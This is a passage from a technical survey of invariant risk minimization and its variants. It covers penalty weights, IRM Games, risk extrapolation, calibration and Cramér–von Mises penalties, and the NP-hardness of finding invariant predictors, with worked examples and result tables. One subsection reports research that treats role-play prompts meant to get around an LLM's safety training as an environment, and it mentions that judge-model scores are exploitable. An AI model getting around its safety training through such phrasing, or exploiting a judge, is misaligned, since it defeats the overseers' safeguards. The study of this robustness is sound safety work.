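The gradients in the two rows point in exactly opposite directions, so any small change that lowers the loss raises the penalty. The first gradient is 100 times as long as the second. At λ = 1,000 the gradients are again opposed, but their lengths differ by a factor of 1,000. The weight sets the trade-off at which training stops, where a small further decrease in the penalty would raise the loss by λ times as much.

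Solutions of this kind are called Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change improves one objective without worsening the other. They form a curve from the ERM solution to the invariant predictor. An optimiser that handles the objectives separately can avoid some problems caused by a badly scaled sum, such as a penalty that dominates the early steps. But it still needs a preference between the objectives to select a point on the curve, and that preference can't be determined from the training data. The data can be used to measure how much the loss rises as the penalty is reduced, but not how much the shortcut will hurt performance in an unseen environment.

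### A weight that depends on the feature map

*Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* expresses this missing information as a formula. Total variation measures how much a function changes over its domain, and engineers use it to remove noise from images while keeping sharp edges. Lai and Wang interpret the IRMv1 penalty as a measure of how the loss varies with the classifier as the environment changes.

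Their version changes the penalty slightly by squaring the average absolute slope of the loss over the environments, whereas IRMv1 averages the squared slopes. If the slopes in two environments are 0.1 and −0.1, both penalties equal 0.01. If they are 0.1 and 0, the IRMv1 penalty is 0.005 and the new one is 0.0025.

They then prove that, for their penalty, no single λ can in general make the penalised problem equivalent to minimising the loss in the worst environment. The weight must be allowed to vary with the feature map Φ. If the average absolute slope is above zero, the required weight follows from rearranging their equation:

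λ(Φ) = (worst-case loss − average loss) / (average absolute slope)².

With this weight, the penalised loss equals the worst-case loss for every Φ, so both have the same minimum. The theorem takes the averages over all possible environments, but a simplified version with training averages shows what the formula demands. Take a predictor that outputs 0.7 times the colour bit, trained with colour errors of 10% and 20%. Its average training loss is 0.255 and its squared average slope is 0.0049. The weight then depends on the worst environment one expects:

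| Colour error in the worst environment | Loss there | Required λ |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.465 | 43 |
| 50% | 0.745 | 100 |
| 90% | 1.305 | 214 |

The three rows have the same training data but make different assumptions about the test environment, and λ expresses that assumption as a number. The formula therefore explains what the weight should be, but nobody can evaluate it without knowing the worst-case loss. Lai and Wang also prove that the result carries over from training to test only if the training environments cover all possible environments, in a technical sense.

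Their experiments compare the changed penalty with IRM and ERM, and leave an adaptive weight to future work. Each figure is an average of ten runs:

| Task | ERM | IRM | New penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising smiles in CelebA, accuracy | 64.0% | 82.5% | 83.5% |
| Predicting income from census data, accuracy | 82.2% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Predicting house prices, squared error | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

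The new penalty raises IRM's accuracy by about one point in the first two tasks. On house prices, it cuts IRM's error nearly in half, but only to the level of ERM's.

Later work on the total-variation model learns the weight during training. λ can't simply be trained like the other parameters, because the objective is the loss plus λ times a penalty that is never negative. Minimising this over λ sets λ to zero, and maximising it increases λ without limit unless the penalty vanishes. A learned weight therefore needs something else to control it, such as a cap, a step size or a limit on how long it may grow. These settings may be easier to choose than λ, but they still determine how strongly the model avoids the shortcut. The augmented Lagrangian method that Huh and Baidya applied to IRMv1 similarly adjusts its correction terms automatically, but it aims for a penalty of exactly zero, which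 can be the wrong target with a finite sample.

### A penalty that is less sensitive

A penalty whose weight hardly matters would be almost as good as a reliable way to choose the weight. Behnam and Wang report something close to this for their own method. It uses a kernel measure of statistical dependence to test three kinds of invariance: whether the features are independent of the environment, whether they are independent of it given the label, and whether the label is independent of the environment given the features. Training then concentrates on whichever condition the data come closest to satisfying.

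They varied the weight on synthetic data in which the inputs and the label influence each other to different degrees. The table gives accuracy in a shifted test environment:

| Main direction of influence | ERM | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to label | 34.4% | 46.0% | 46.8% | 47.8% | 50.2% |
| Both equally | 61.2% | 69.0% | 70.3% | 70.4% | 73.9% |
| Label to inputs | 98.5% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

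Accuracy changes by at most five points, and even the worst weight beats ERM. This would be valuable because a practitioner could pick any weight in the range without seeing test data. Behnam and Wang used the test domain to choose the weight, but doing so gained them little on these data.

The stability may come from dividing each dependence measure by its standard deviation, which puts the penalty on a known scale. The IRMv1 penalty has no such scale. In regression its effective weight changes with the units of the data, and in classification its size depends on how confident the network is.

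However, the comparison with IRMv1 is uneven, because Behnam and Wang's sweep covers a factor of ten, whereas DomainBed searches a factor of a million for IRM. IRMv1's accuracy also changed by only a few points in most cases when Grunenwald and colleagues varied the weight from 50 to 125. In two of Behnam and Wang's three settings, accuracy is still rising at the largest weight, so the best value may lie outside their range.

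The sweep also has no run without the penalty (λ = 0). The method trains on the worst half of the environments instead of the average over all of them, which could explain part of its lead over ERM at every weight. If so, the curve is flat partly because the penalty has little effect at these weights, and a penalty with little effect would not help remove a shortcut.

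## Do repaired penalties remove the failures?

If changing one part of IRMv1 fixes a failure, that part was probably at fault. Since 2019, researchers have changed almost every part: the fixed classifier, the condition the penalty tests, the quantity that has to stay constant, and the range of environments it covers. Several of these changes fix the two-bit failure, but some of them fail on examples that IRMv1 solves.

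### Freeing the classifier

If the fixed classifier is to blame, letting it vary again should help. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, give each training environment its own classifier. The model predicts with the average of these classifiers, and each environment adjusts only its own, to lower its own loss. Training looks for a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no environment can gain by changing its classifier alone. With two environments, this means that

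w₁ minimises R₁(½(w₁ + w₂)∘Φ) with w₂ held fixed,

and the same for w₂ with w₁ held fixed.

They prove that the equilibria give exactly the predictors that satisfy the constraint of full IRM, as long as sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. The first environment can make the average equal any classifier w′ by setting w₁ = 2w′ − w₂, so at an equilibrium the average must already be the best classifier for every environment. The theorem covers non-linear classifiers, which is why *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) describes the method as removing IRMv1's linearity limit. An equilibrium with unrestricted classifiers therefore excludes the mixed predictor in the two-bit example.

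However, training may not reach an equilibrium. One version of the method fixes Φ so that every classifier sees the whole image. An equilibrium on Colored MNIST would then require one function of digit and colour to be optimal in both environments. No such function exists, because colour's error rate differs between them. Ahuja and colleagues prove that fixing Φ loses nothing, but they compare it only with invertible feature maps, which cannot discard colour. In the two-bit version with squared loss, the optimal colour coefficient is 0.71 in one environment and 0.49 in the other. If each environment's classifier is fully optimised in turn, the average coefficient jumps between these two values while the separate classifiers drift apart without limit.

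The experiments show similar behaviour. On Colored Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, training accuracy swung between about 88% and 75%, and the two classifiers relied on colour in opposite directions. Ahuja and colleagues stop training in the low-accuracy state, where the classifiers' average is almost uncorrelated with colour. They choose the accuracy threshold by looking at the training curve, so it partly replaces λ.

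| Test | ERM | IRMv1 | Games, fixed Φ | Games, learned Φ | ERM without shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10.5% | 62.8% | 59.9% | 49.1% | 71.4% |
| Colored Fashion MNIST | 22.5% | 55.3% | 69.3% | 70.2% | 74.7% |
| Coloured simple shapes | 10.0% | 51.8% | 48.6% | 50.0% | 67.0% |
| Clothing with patches of noise | 20.1% | 63.9% | 62.0% | 61.5% | 74.7% |

The game is clearly more accurate than IRMv1 on only one of the four tests. Its more consistent benefit is stability. On Colored MNIST, the game with Φ fixed had a standard deviation between runs of 2.7 points, compared with 9.6 for IRMv1.

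Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation*, object that an average of several classifiers is not the single invariant classifier that IRM requires. Their two-level method, BLOC-IRM, starts from a shared classifier, takes one gradient step for each environment, and averages the results to get the new shared classifier. It then updates Φ to lower the training loss plus λ times a penalty, the squared gradient with respect to all the classifier's parameters instead of a single scale.

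Neither of these two changes helped by itself on Colored MNIST, but together they added about one point. IRMv1 scored 68.3%. Using the larger gradient without the two-level training gave 68.4%, and using two-level training with IRMv1's scalar penalty gave 67.1%. The full method reached 69.5%, still about four points below a greyscale network.

This is weak evidence about the fixed classifier, because the two-bit version of Colored MNIST has no mixed solution when the digit error is 25%. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which Kamath and colleagues had found IRMv1 to fail, and report a consistent improvement. In theory, the repair depends on the classifier being non-linear. With a linear classifier, BLOC-IRM, like the Gram-matrix penalty, gives zero penalty to a Φ that outputs only the mixed feature. A non-linear classifier may not fix this either, since a gradient measures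 only the effect of small changes to the current parameters. If a ReLU classifier acts linearly on all the data, those changes are linear too.

### Batch size and test environments

Zhang and colleagues also found that two habits in earlier experiments distort comparisons between methods. One was computing each update on Colored MNIST from all 50,000 images, as most researchers had done, following the 2019 code. Using batches of about 1,000 images raised the average accuracy of seven methods from 67.0% to 68.4%. It also nearly eliminated the differences between them, as all seven scored between 67.7% and 68.8%.

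The small-batch runs also made thousands of updates instead of 500, and Zhang and colleagues retuned the settings for them. Still, a change in the training procedure mattered about as much as the choice of penalty.

The other habit is testing in a single environment, usually one with a colour error of 90%. Zhang and colleagues tested in 19 environments, with colour errors from 5% to 95%. IRM Games ranked above IRMv1 at 90% but below it when the error was under 40%. In the full-batch runs, the accuracy of IRM Games varied by 8.8 points between environments, and that of IRMv1 by 3.4. A predictor that uses colour in reverse gains accuracy at 90% and loses it at 10%, so testing only in a reversed environment can make a method that overcorrects look better than it is.

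The first dataset below has an artificial shortcut and the other three do not. On those three, the repairs made very little difference:

| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | IRM Games | BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR photographs with MNIST digits | 40.4% | 61.5% | 60.4% | 63.7% |
| CelebA | 72.4% | 72.5% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| VLCS | 63.2% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 63.6% |
| PACS | 70.0% | 68.9% | 68.1% | 70.3% |

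### Testing more than the scale

A predictor is calibrated if the average label among inputs given the same output equals that output. For squared loss, calibration in every environment is the full IRM condition. Yoshida and Slavakis credit Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) with showing that calibration in every environment guarantees IRM's optimality and that adding a calibration term to ERM can improve performance in new environments.

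Calibration excludes the mixed predictor, whose outputs are too high when the two bits agree and too low when they differ. But the most obvious calibration penalty, the average squared gap between outputs and correct values, is hard to minimise. The table shows its sum over the two environments. As before, the output is a times the digit when the bits agree and b times the digit when they differ.

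| Predictor | a | b | Calibration penalty | IRMv1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.002 | 0.0000035 |
| Mixed | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Almost correct | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.091 | 0.0000054 |
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty is largest just before the correct answer, then drops to zero. If a and b differ even slightly, you can tell from the size of the output whether the bits agree, and the penalty is computed separately for each of the two groups. Once a equals b, the groups merge and their errors cancel. The squared distance between classifiers, which Arjovsky and colleagues rejected in 2019, has the same kind of jump. Grouping similar outputs smooths out the jump but requires choosing how wide each group should be.

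Even requiring perfect calibration fails if the digit, colour and label in the two-bit example are replaced with jointly Gaussian variables that have mean zero and the same variances and correlations. For such variables, the average label given the output is always a multiple of the output, so a predictor is calibrated if rescaling its output cannot reduce its loss. The mixed predictor is therefore calibrated in every environment of the family, including the reversed one. Its losses are the same as in the two-bit example, lower than the correct predictor's in training and higher after the reversal.

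In the Gaussian version, the mixture satisfies full IRM, the IRM game and calibration. The failure there comes from IRM's own condition, combined with environments that vary in only one way, whereas the failure in the two-bit version comes from fixing the classifier.

### The Cramér–von Mises penalty

A test of the size of the errors might detect what a test of averages misses. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, start from the assumption that the label is the causal predictor's output plus independent noise. The mean squared error should then be the same at every predicted value. Equivalently, for every threshold s,

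E[(Y − f)² · 1{f ≤ s}] = E[(Y − f)²] · P(f ≤ s),

where 1{f ≤ s} is 1 if the prediction is at most s and 0 otherwise. The penalty squares the difference between the two sides and averages it over the distribution of predictions. This is a form of the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which measures the distance between two distributions. Yang and colleagues designed the penalty for data from one environment, but they also give a version that computes it in each environment and averages the results.

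With two bits, the penalty rejects the mixed predictor. In the first training environment, the mixed predictor's mean squared error is 0.11 when the bits agree and 0.86 when they differ, while the correct predictor's error is 0.36 at both of its outputs.

A predictor that uses only colour has two outputs, and by symmetry it is equally accurate for both, so its penalty is zero in every environment. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, it also has a lower training loss than one that uses the digit (0.255 against 0.375), so training with the penalty would select the colour predictor. The theory does not cover this case because it assumes that predictions have a continuous distribution.

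Yang and colleagues show that for Gaussian data from a single environment, the ordinary least-squares predictor has zero penalty, so no λ can move the solution away from ERM. With several Gaussian environments, their condition for linear predictors simplifies to E[f·Y] = E[f²], which is the scalar IRM condition, so the mixture again satisfies it.

Their simulations deliberately use non-Gaussian noise, and the penalty works well in them. In a linear example with one cause and one effect of the label, ERM's mean squared error rose from 2.9 to between 8.9 and 13.9 when the effect's behaviour changed. The penalised model's error stayed at about 4.0 throughout, as did the causal predictor's.

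With a small neural network, the result depended on λ. Setting λ to 100 or 500 brought the model closest to the causal predictor, at a distance of 0.41 against 0.70 for ERM. At 10,000 the distance was 0.80, worse than ERM's, although the largest error over the three tested shifts was lowest at 5,000. Yang and colleagues derive a bound that suggests increasing λ with the square root of the sample size. Kamath and colleagues had left the corresponding rate for IRMv1 open. The bound doesn't give a value of λ for a particular dataset, and choosing one remains unsolved here too.

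Yang and colleagues also predicted the activity of one gene from nine others, using cells in which researchers had suppressed particular genes. With one such intervention in the training data, the per-environment penalty had a worst-case error of 0.73, compared with 1.11 for pooled least squares. With ten interventions, the extra environments lowered the error of least squares to 0.82 but left the penalty's error at about 0.73. Yang and colleagues chose each method's settings using test errors, and they did not include IRMv1 in these comparisons.

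### Changing what has to stay constant

Risk extrapolation, which Krueger, Caballero and colleagues proposed in 2020, drops IRM's condition and asks for equal losses. Its simpler form, V-REx, minimises

average of Rₑ + λ · variance of Rₑ,

with both taken over the training environments. The name comes from another form of the method, which Yoshida and Slavakis explain. A model's loss is linear in the data distribution, so a weighted sum of the environments' losses, with some weights negative, can stand for the loss in an environment outside the observed range. Training then minimises the worst such combination.

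Requiring equal losses rules out the mixture both with two bits and with Gaussian variables. But V-REx fails on the three-variable example that introduced IRM, where the label noise has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The correct predictor, X1, therefore has mean squared errors of 10 and 20. The only linear predictor with equal errors is X2 alone, which has an error of 1 in both environments, so V-REx with a large λ selects this pure shortcut.

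Huh and Baidya keep the average output given the label constant across environments, rather than the average label given the output. The practical version requires E[f·Y] to be equal in all training environments. Its advantages over scalar IRM are that the equation compares environments directly and, for a linear model, is linear in the coefficients. In their small regression example, gradient descent reached the correct predictor from every starting point they tried, while most IRMv1 runs ended elsewhere. They prove, without assuming Gaussian features, that for linear models the method removes all shortcut features if there are more environments than shortcuts and the environments vary enough. They also report near-optimal results on images.

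The method assumes that the label has the same distribution in every environment, but in the three-variable example it doesn't. E[X1·Y] is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the practical version rejects the correct predictor, and the best one left is zero. The unrestricted version accepts every linear predictor, because the average of X1 given Y is Y/2 in both environments and the average of X2 given Y is Y in both. Minimizing the loss then gives the ERM solution.

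The table shows which linear predictor each condition selects with squared loss and unlimited data, if training satisfies the condition exactly.

| Condition | Two bits, digit error 10% | Gaussian version | Three variables | Two-bit Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar IRM | Mixture | Mixture | Correct | Correct |
| Full IRM, IRM game or calibration | Correct | Mixture | Correct | Correct |
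| Cramér–von Mises, per environment | Correct | Mixture | Correct | Colour alone |
| Equal losses (V-REx) | Correct | Correct | Shortcut alone | Correct |
| Equal E[f·Y] | Correct | Correct | Zero | Correct |

No row of the table is correct in every column. Each condition relies on an assumption about what stays the same between environments. Colored MNIST satisfies most of these assumptions, which may be why the methods score so similarly on it. In Zhang and colleagues' small-batch runs, risk extrapolation scored 68.4% and IRMv1 scored 68.3%.

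### Adding an information bottleneck

An information bottleneck penalizes the amount of information the features carry. Yoshida and Slavakis attribute its use with IRM to Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), who apply it to the feature map. The idea is that among predictors that satisfy the IRM penalty, the one with the simplest features is less likely to include a shortcut.

Whether this fixes the two-bit failure depends on how one measures information. Entropy, in bits, is about 1.85 for the mixed predictor's output, 1 for the correct predictor's and 0 for the zero predictor's. If each bit of entropy adds between roughly 0.025 and 0.32 to the loss, the correct predictor has the lowest total of the three.

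Variance is easier to compute, but in this example no weight γ on it selects the correct predictor. Every predictor that passes the scalar test has a loss of ½ − ½E[f²]. The variance here is E[f²], so adding γ times the variance gives ½ + (γ − ½)E[f²]. If γ is below ½, this total is lowest for the mixture, which has the largest outputs. If γ is above ½, it is lowest for the zero predictor.

### Extrapolating the penalty

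Yoshida and Slavakis address a shortage of different environments. They want to extrapolate the IRMv1 penalty in the way that risk extrapolation extrapolates the loss, but the penalty is not linear in the data distribution, because it averages the derivative first and then squares it. They reverse the order and average the squared derivative of each example:

Jₑ = E[(derivative of the example's loss with respect to w, at w = 1)²].

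One version of their penalty sums Jₑ over the environments and penalises its variance between them. The other, mm-IRMv1, takes the worst weighted combination of the Jₑ, again with some weights negative. With two environments and a lower limit of −1 on the weights, this combination equals twice the larger Jₑ, minus the smaller one.

They first tried this on linear data in which the size of the noise differs between environments. The table gives the mean squared error of the coefficients on the causal inputs, whose true value is 1.

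| Noise scales in training | IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.01 |

The improvement is large in the first two rows. In the last row, where the environments are most alike, the error is 1.01, which is no better than setting all the causal coefficients to zero.

In image tests with a ResNet-18, the variance version raised accuracy on Colored MNIST from 64.7% to 68.1%, but changed it by half a point or less on Colored Fashion MNIST, PACS and VLCS. Adding the variance version to Bayesian IRM raised accuracy on Colored MNIST from 66.5% to 69.0%. Models for the two coloured datasets were chosen using data from the test environment.

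Squaring before averaging stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling, which removes one way for a bad predictor to avoid the penalty, but it also penalizes the correct predictor when labels are noisy. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST with logistic loss, the correct predictor has a Jₑ of 0.23 in each environment, whereas its IRMv1 penalty is zero. With the variance version, predicting nothing therefore has a lower total objective than the correct predictor at any λ above about 0.6.

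With unlimited data and a very large weight, the exact solution has tiny outputs with the same signs as the pooled ERM predictor's, so it still relies on colour. Yoshida and Slavakis used a weight of a million on Colored MNIST, so their improvement can't come from this exact solution. It probably depends on the path training takes and when it stops.

The new penalty doesn't fix the original two-bit failure either. The mixed predictor's Jₑ is 0.09 in one environment and 0.11 in the other, while the correct predictor's is 0.23 in both. Within the range of settings searched in the image experiments, the mixed predictor has a lower loss and a lower penalty than the correct one.

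### Large networks and the non-linear theorem

All these penalties are computed on the training data, so a network can nearly satisfy them by fitting every training label with the same large margin. Its losses are then practically equal in all environments, it is almost perfectly calibrated on the training data, its average output given the label is constant, and every example's derivative is close to zero. In the IRM game, no environment could gain much by changing its classifier. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all the methods they tested, including BLOC-IRM, lost accuracy on Colored MNIST when the hidden layers were wider than 390 units. Bayesian IRM, Sparse IRM and BLOC-IRM held up best at widths of 800 or more.

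The repaired penalties also fail to rule out the ball construction of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because it barely differs from the correct predictor on the training data and so violates each of these conditions by a minute amount at most. Requiring an exact equilibrium of the IRM game would exclude it in principle, but not on any realistic dataset. Changing the penalty does not avoid the problem, but the proof by Huh and Baidya does, by restricting the model to linear functions of the features.

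### Invariance penalties in language-model training

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) also tried V-REx on language models in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*. They wanted a model to behave the same way however someone phrases a request, for instance as a multiple-choice question or inside a role-play meant to get around its safety training. They treated each type of phrasing as an environment. A program can reliably check the multiple-choice answers, but another model has to judge the open-ended ones, and its scores are noisy and easier to exploit.

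They trained Qwen-2.5-14B with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, either alone or with an invariance penalty. The table gives the share of tasks on which the model handled every phrasing correctly. "New" prompts were generated with different models and procedures than the training prompts.

| Training | Safety, familiar | Safety, new | Moral reasoning, familiar | Moral reasoning, new | Maths, familiar |
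|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.2% | 13.7% | 34.3% | 14.7% | 64.6% |
| GRPO with V-REx | 35.4% | 8.8% | 7.2% | 3.7% | 60.7% |
| GRPO with anchored penalty | 84.6% | 60.8% | 59.9% | 47.8% | 63.7% |

V-REx made the model less consistent in all five columns. Wang and colleagues explain that a variance penalty can equalise losses by making the better environment worse. With two environments, raising the lower loss reduces the V-REx objective once λ times the gap between the losses exceeds 1. Their anchored penalty treats the loss on checkable questions as a fixed target and moves only the loss on open-ended questions towards it. This requires knowing in advance which environment to trust. In maths, where a program can check most answers, V-REx lowered the score by only four points on familiar prompts, and the anchored penalty brought no gain.

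## Is finding invariance hard for any method?

Some problems could remain even with unlimited data and a penalty that accepted exactly the predictors that satisfy full IRM, so they don't come from the form of the IRMv1 penalty. Training might select the wrong one of several invariant predictors. A relation that is stable in training might change in a new environment, and the search for an invariant predictor might take impossibly long.

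### Two invariant predictors

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* contains an example in which full IRM makes the wrong choice. The label is +1 or −1, and the inputs X1 and X2 can each be −1, 0 or 1. X1 takes each value with probability 1/3 in every environment. X2 is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ and is otherwise equally likely to be −1 or 1. The number θ varies by environment and lies between −1/6 and 1/3.

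In every environment, the average label is 0.3·X1 given X1 alone and 0.3·X2 given X2 alone. Given both inputs, it depends on θ. So f₁ = 0.3·X1 and f₂ = 0.3·X2 both satisfy full IRM, but no predictor that uses both inputs does. With half the squared error as the loss, f₁ has a loss of 0.47 everywhere and f₂ has a loss of

0.47 + 0.09θ.

If θ is negative in every training environment, f₂ has the lower training loss and full IRM selects it. f₂ then does worse than f₁ wherever θ is positive. Adding more environments with a negative θ doesn't help, because f₂ really is invariant.

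The damage is limited, though, because the loss of f₂ never exceeds 0.50, the loss from predicting nothing. With these labels and squared loss, no predictor that satisfies the IRM condition in an environment can do worse there than predicting nothing. ERM fails much more seriously, with a loss of 0.98 on reversed colours in the two-bit version of Colored MNIST.

Kamath and colleagues note that requiring the features and the label to have the same joint distribution in every environment, which is a stronger condition, would select f₁. But no predictor can meet this condition if the share of each label varies between environments. Requiring equal losses, as V-REx does, would also exclude f₂ if θ varies in training, but it selects the shortcut in the three-variable example.

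### When invariance extends to new environments

Kamath and colleagues also ask when a predictor that is invariant across the training environments stays invariant in other environments. They describe each environment by a parameter θ, which determines the probability of every combination of input and label. Training covers only some values of θ.

Continuous change in these probabilities with θ is not enough. They prove that for one continuous family, with θ between 0 and 1, training on all of the infinitely many environments with θ below ¼ still fails to identify the predictors that are invariant across the whole family, because the family can start to behave differently at ¼. For instance, colour might keep an error rate of 10% as image brightness varies during training, but that rate might start to rise once brightness goes beyond the training range.

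Analytic families can't do this. A function is analytic if a power series describes it around every point, so its values on a short interval determine it everywhere. Suppose the probabilities are analytic in θ, the possible values of θ form a connected open set, and the inputs and labels have finitely many values. Then almost any two training environments have the same fully invariant predictors as the whole family. For each way of grouping the inputs into features that is not invariant, the average labels differ between almost all pairs of environments. There are only finitely many groupings, so two environments chosen at random almost certainly rule out all the non-invariant ones.

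The corresponding proof for scalar IRM must exclude infinitely many candidates, so it needs a much larger training set, such as every θ in some interval. Full IRM also needs this if the inputs can take infinitely many values. Even then, the scalar result shows only that a predictor that passes the scalar test in training also passes it elsewhere. The mixed predictor in the two-bit example passes the test everywhere but still relies on colour.

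These theorems offer limited reassurance in practice. "Almost any two environments" includes pairs too similar to tell apart with any realistic sample, and training data cannot show that unseen environments belong to the same analytic family.

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) makes such assumptions explicit. The user draws a causal diagram and marks which mechanisms may differ in the new environment. The method then searches for the highest error rate compatible with the diagram and the training data. In one example, the label has ten observed causes and one hidden cause. An input W reflects the hidden cause, though less reliably in the new environment. Another input, Z, copies the label 90% of the time and W otherwise.

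| Inputs used | Error, first training environment | Error, second training environment | Error, new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Observed causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The causal predictor is perfectly stable, but Z, an effect of the label, is much more accurate. Z works because the mechanism that produces it stays the same. If that mechanism could change, Z might fail as colour does in Colored MNIST, and the training data would look identical whether or not it could change. The philosophical case for invariance has the same gap. Lopez-Paz adopts a definition of objective facts as those invariant under all "admissible transformations", and someone has to decide which transformations are admissible.

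### Why an exact search is NP-hard

Even if the right predictor is unique and stays invariant everywhere, finding it may be impractical. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove this for linear regression with two environments. They assume the exact covariances are known, so the difficulty does not come from sampling error.

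For a subset S of the d inputs, the best linear coefficients in environment e are

(Σ_S)⁻¹u_S,

where Σ_S contains the covariances among the chosen inputs and u_S their covariances with the label. The problem is to decide whether some subset has the same non-zero vector of coefficients in both environments. Checking one subset is quick, but 100 inputs have about 10³⁰ subsets. The theorem shows that the problem is NP-hard. If some algorithm solved every case in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of d, then P would equal NP, contrary to a long-standing conjecture.

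The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a regression problem. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the question is whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause. The three variables in a clause can be set in eight ways, seven of which satisfy it. For c clauses, the proof creates one regression input for each clause and satisfying setting, plus one extra, for a total of d = 7c + 1 inputs.

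In the first environment the inputs are uncorrelated and every chosen input has a coefficient of 1. An invariant subset must therefore have coefficients of 1 in the second environment too. There, the covariance of two inputs is larger by 1 if they conflict, either because they are different settings of the same clause or because they give some variable opposite values. For each chosen input other than the extra one, the equation for a coefficient of 1 is

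5d + (number of conflicts with other chosen inputs) + ½·(1 if the extra input is chosen) = 5d + ½.

This holds only if the subset contains the extra input and no conflicts. The equation for the extra input is

5d + ½·(number of other chosen inputs) = 5d + ½c,

so the subset must contain exactly c other inputs. Since two settings of the same clause conflict, it contains one satisfying setting for each clause, and together these settings solve the puzzle.

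Each solution to the puzzle corresponds to exactly one invariant subset, so a puzzle with a single solution gives a regression problem with a single invariant subset. 3SAT remains hard even with a promise that there is at most one solution, though the proof for this case uses a randomised reduction. Finding an invariant subset is therefore hard even when there is only one and the data are enough to identify it. Gu and colleagues show that the problem also remains hard if most covariances are zero, or if every wrong subset gives clearly different predictions in the two environments.

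If P ≠ NP, even approximate solutions are hard to find, because no polynomial-time method can guarantee a relative error below d^(−ε) for any fixed ε > 0. Sparse regression, which predicts from a few useful inputs, is easier in this respect because fast methods can still guarantee a reasonable error.

The theorem applies to feature maps that keep or drop each input. IRM also allows mixtures of inputs, which makes the search easier. With a linear model and two environments, IRM's condition is two quadratic equations in d coefficients, and a non-zero solution is generally easy to find when d is above 2. But the solutions then include mixtures that rely on shortcuts, as the linear theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues shows, so the answer is less well determined.

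### A relaxation that is fast in easier cases

Gu and colleagues also propose a method that can run quickly if the invariant inputs have a simple enough structure. It minimises

½·(average squared error) + γ·Σⱼ wⱼ|βⱼ|,

where βⱼ is the coefficient of input j and γ is the penalty weight. The number wⱼ measures how much the best predictions from a small subset containing input j vary between environments. The method tries every such subset of up to r inputs and uses the smallest variation it finds. With 100 inputs and r = 2, there are 5,050 subsets to check.

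In one of the paper's examples, the label Y equals X1 plus noise, where X1 and the noise each have variance 1. X2 and X3 are effects of Y. Each equals a multiple of Y plus noise and has variance 1. The multiple is 2/3 for both in the first environment, but in the second it is 1/2 for X2 and 1/4 for X3. With r = 1, the penalties wⱼ are 0 for X1, 1/6 for X2 and 5/12 for X3, so the effects of Y are penalized but its cause is not. (The paper gives 1/4 for X3, which doesn't match its own formula.) When γ is 3.5 or more, the solution has a coefficient of exactly 1 on X1 and 0 on the others.

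The objective is convex, so unlike IRMv1 it has no misleading local minima. Its absolute values can also remove a shortcut completely at a finite weight. Gu and colleagues prove that a large enough γ gives exactly the right coefficients if these are identifiable and every invariant input belongs to some invariant subset of at most r inputs. With n samples per environment and a suitable γ, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to

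√(d·(log n + r·log d)/n).

The condition on subsets is restrictive. Suppose Y is X1 + X2 plus noise, and the correlation ρ between these two causes varies between environments. If both causes have variance 1, regressing Y on X1 alone gives a coefficient of 1 + ρ, which also varies between environments. The same is true of X2, so with r = 1 the method penalises both causes. Setting r = 2 solves this case, but in general r may have to be as large as the number of invariant inputs, and the search can again take exponential time.

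They tested the method on daily returns of two property stocks, training on two periods of 100 days and testing on four later ones. They measured R², the share of variation that a model explains, which is negative if the model does worse than predicting zero. In the worst test period, the method's average R² for one stock was 0.13, compared with 0.05 for the best competitor. For the other stock, the method's average was 0.05 and every competitor's was negative. They did not include IRMv1 in the comparison, and they chose γ using a separate 200-day period, extra data that IRM users may not have.

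### What hardness means for typical data

NP-hardness means that no fast method can solve every case, assuming P ≠ NP. Cases from real data may still be easy, because the regression problems in the proof encode logic puzzles, and there is no reason to expect natural data to do the same. Small problems are easy because a computer can check every subset of the inputs, and 20 inputs have only about a million subsets.

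Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study whether finding invariance is hard in randomly generated data. They assume that in some data the label depends on the inputs only through one hidden direction, which involves few of the inputs, and that exhaustive search can find this direction but no fast method can. They then add a shortcut input, equal to the label times a constant plus noise, and use a different constant in each of two environments. A fast method that recovered the hidden, invariant direction would contradict their assumption. They motivate the assumption with the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network, but they don't claim that it follows from the hardness of that problem.

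We learn little about shortcuts from this result. The added shortcut is easy to detect because its covariance with the label differs between the environments. Finding the hidden direction is hard, but it would be just as hard with one environment and no shortcut. Methods that look for invariance therefore face a difficulty that already exists in ordinary feature discovery. If anything, the construction shows why a network might learn a shortcut rather than the invariant signal, which is harder to find.

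A more practical result in the same paper concerns how different the environments are. In a linear model with Gaussian features and shifts in every shortcut direction, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

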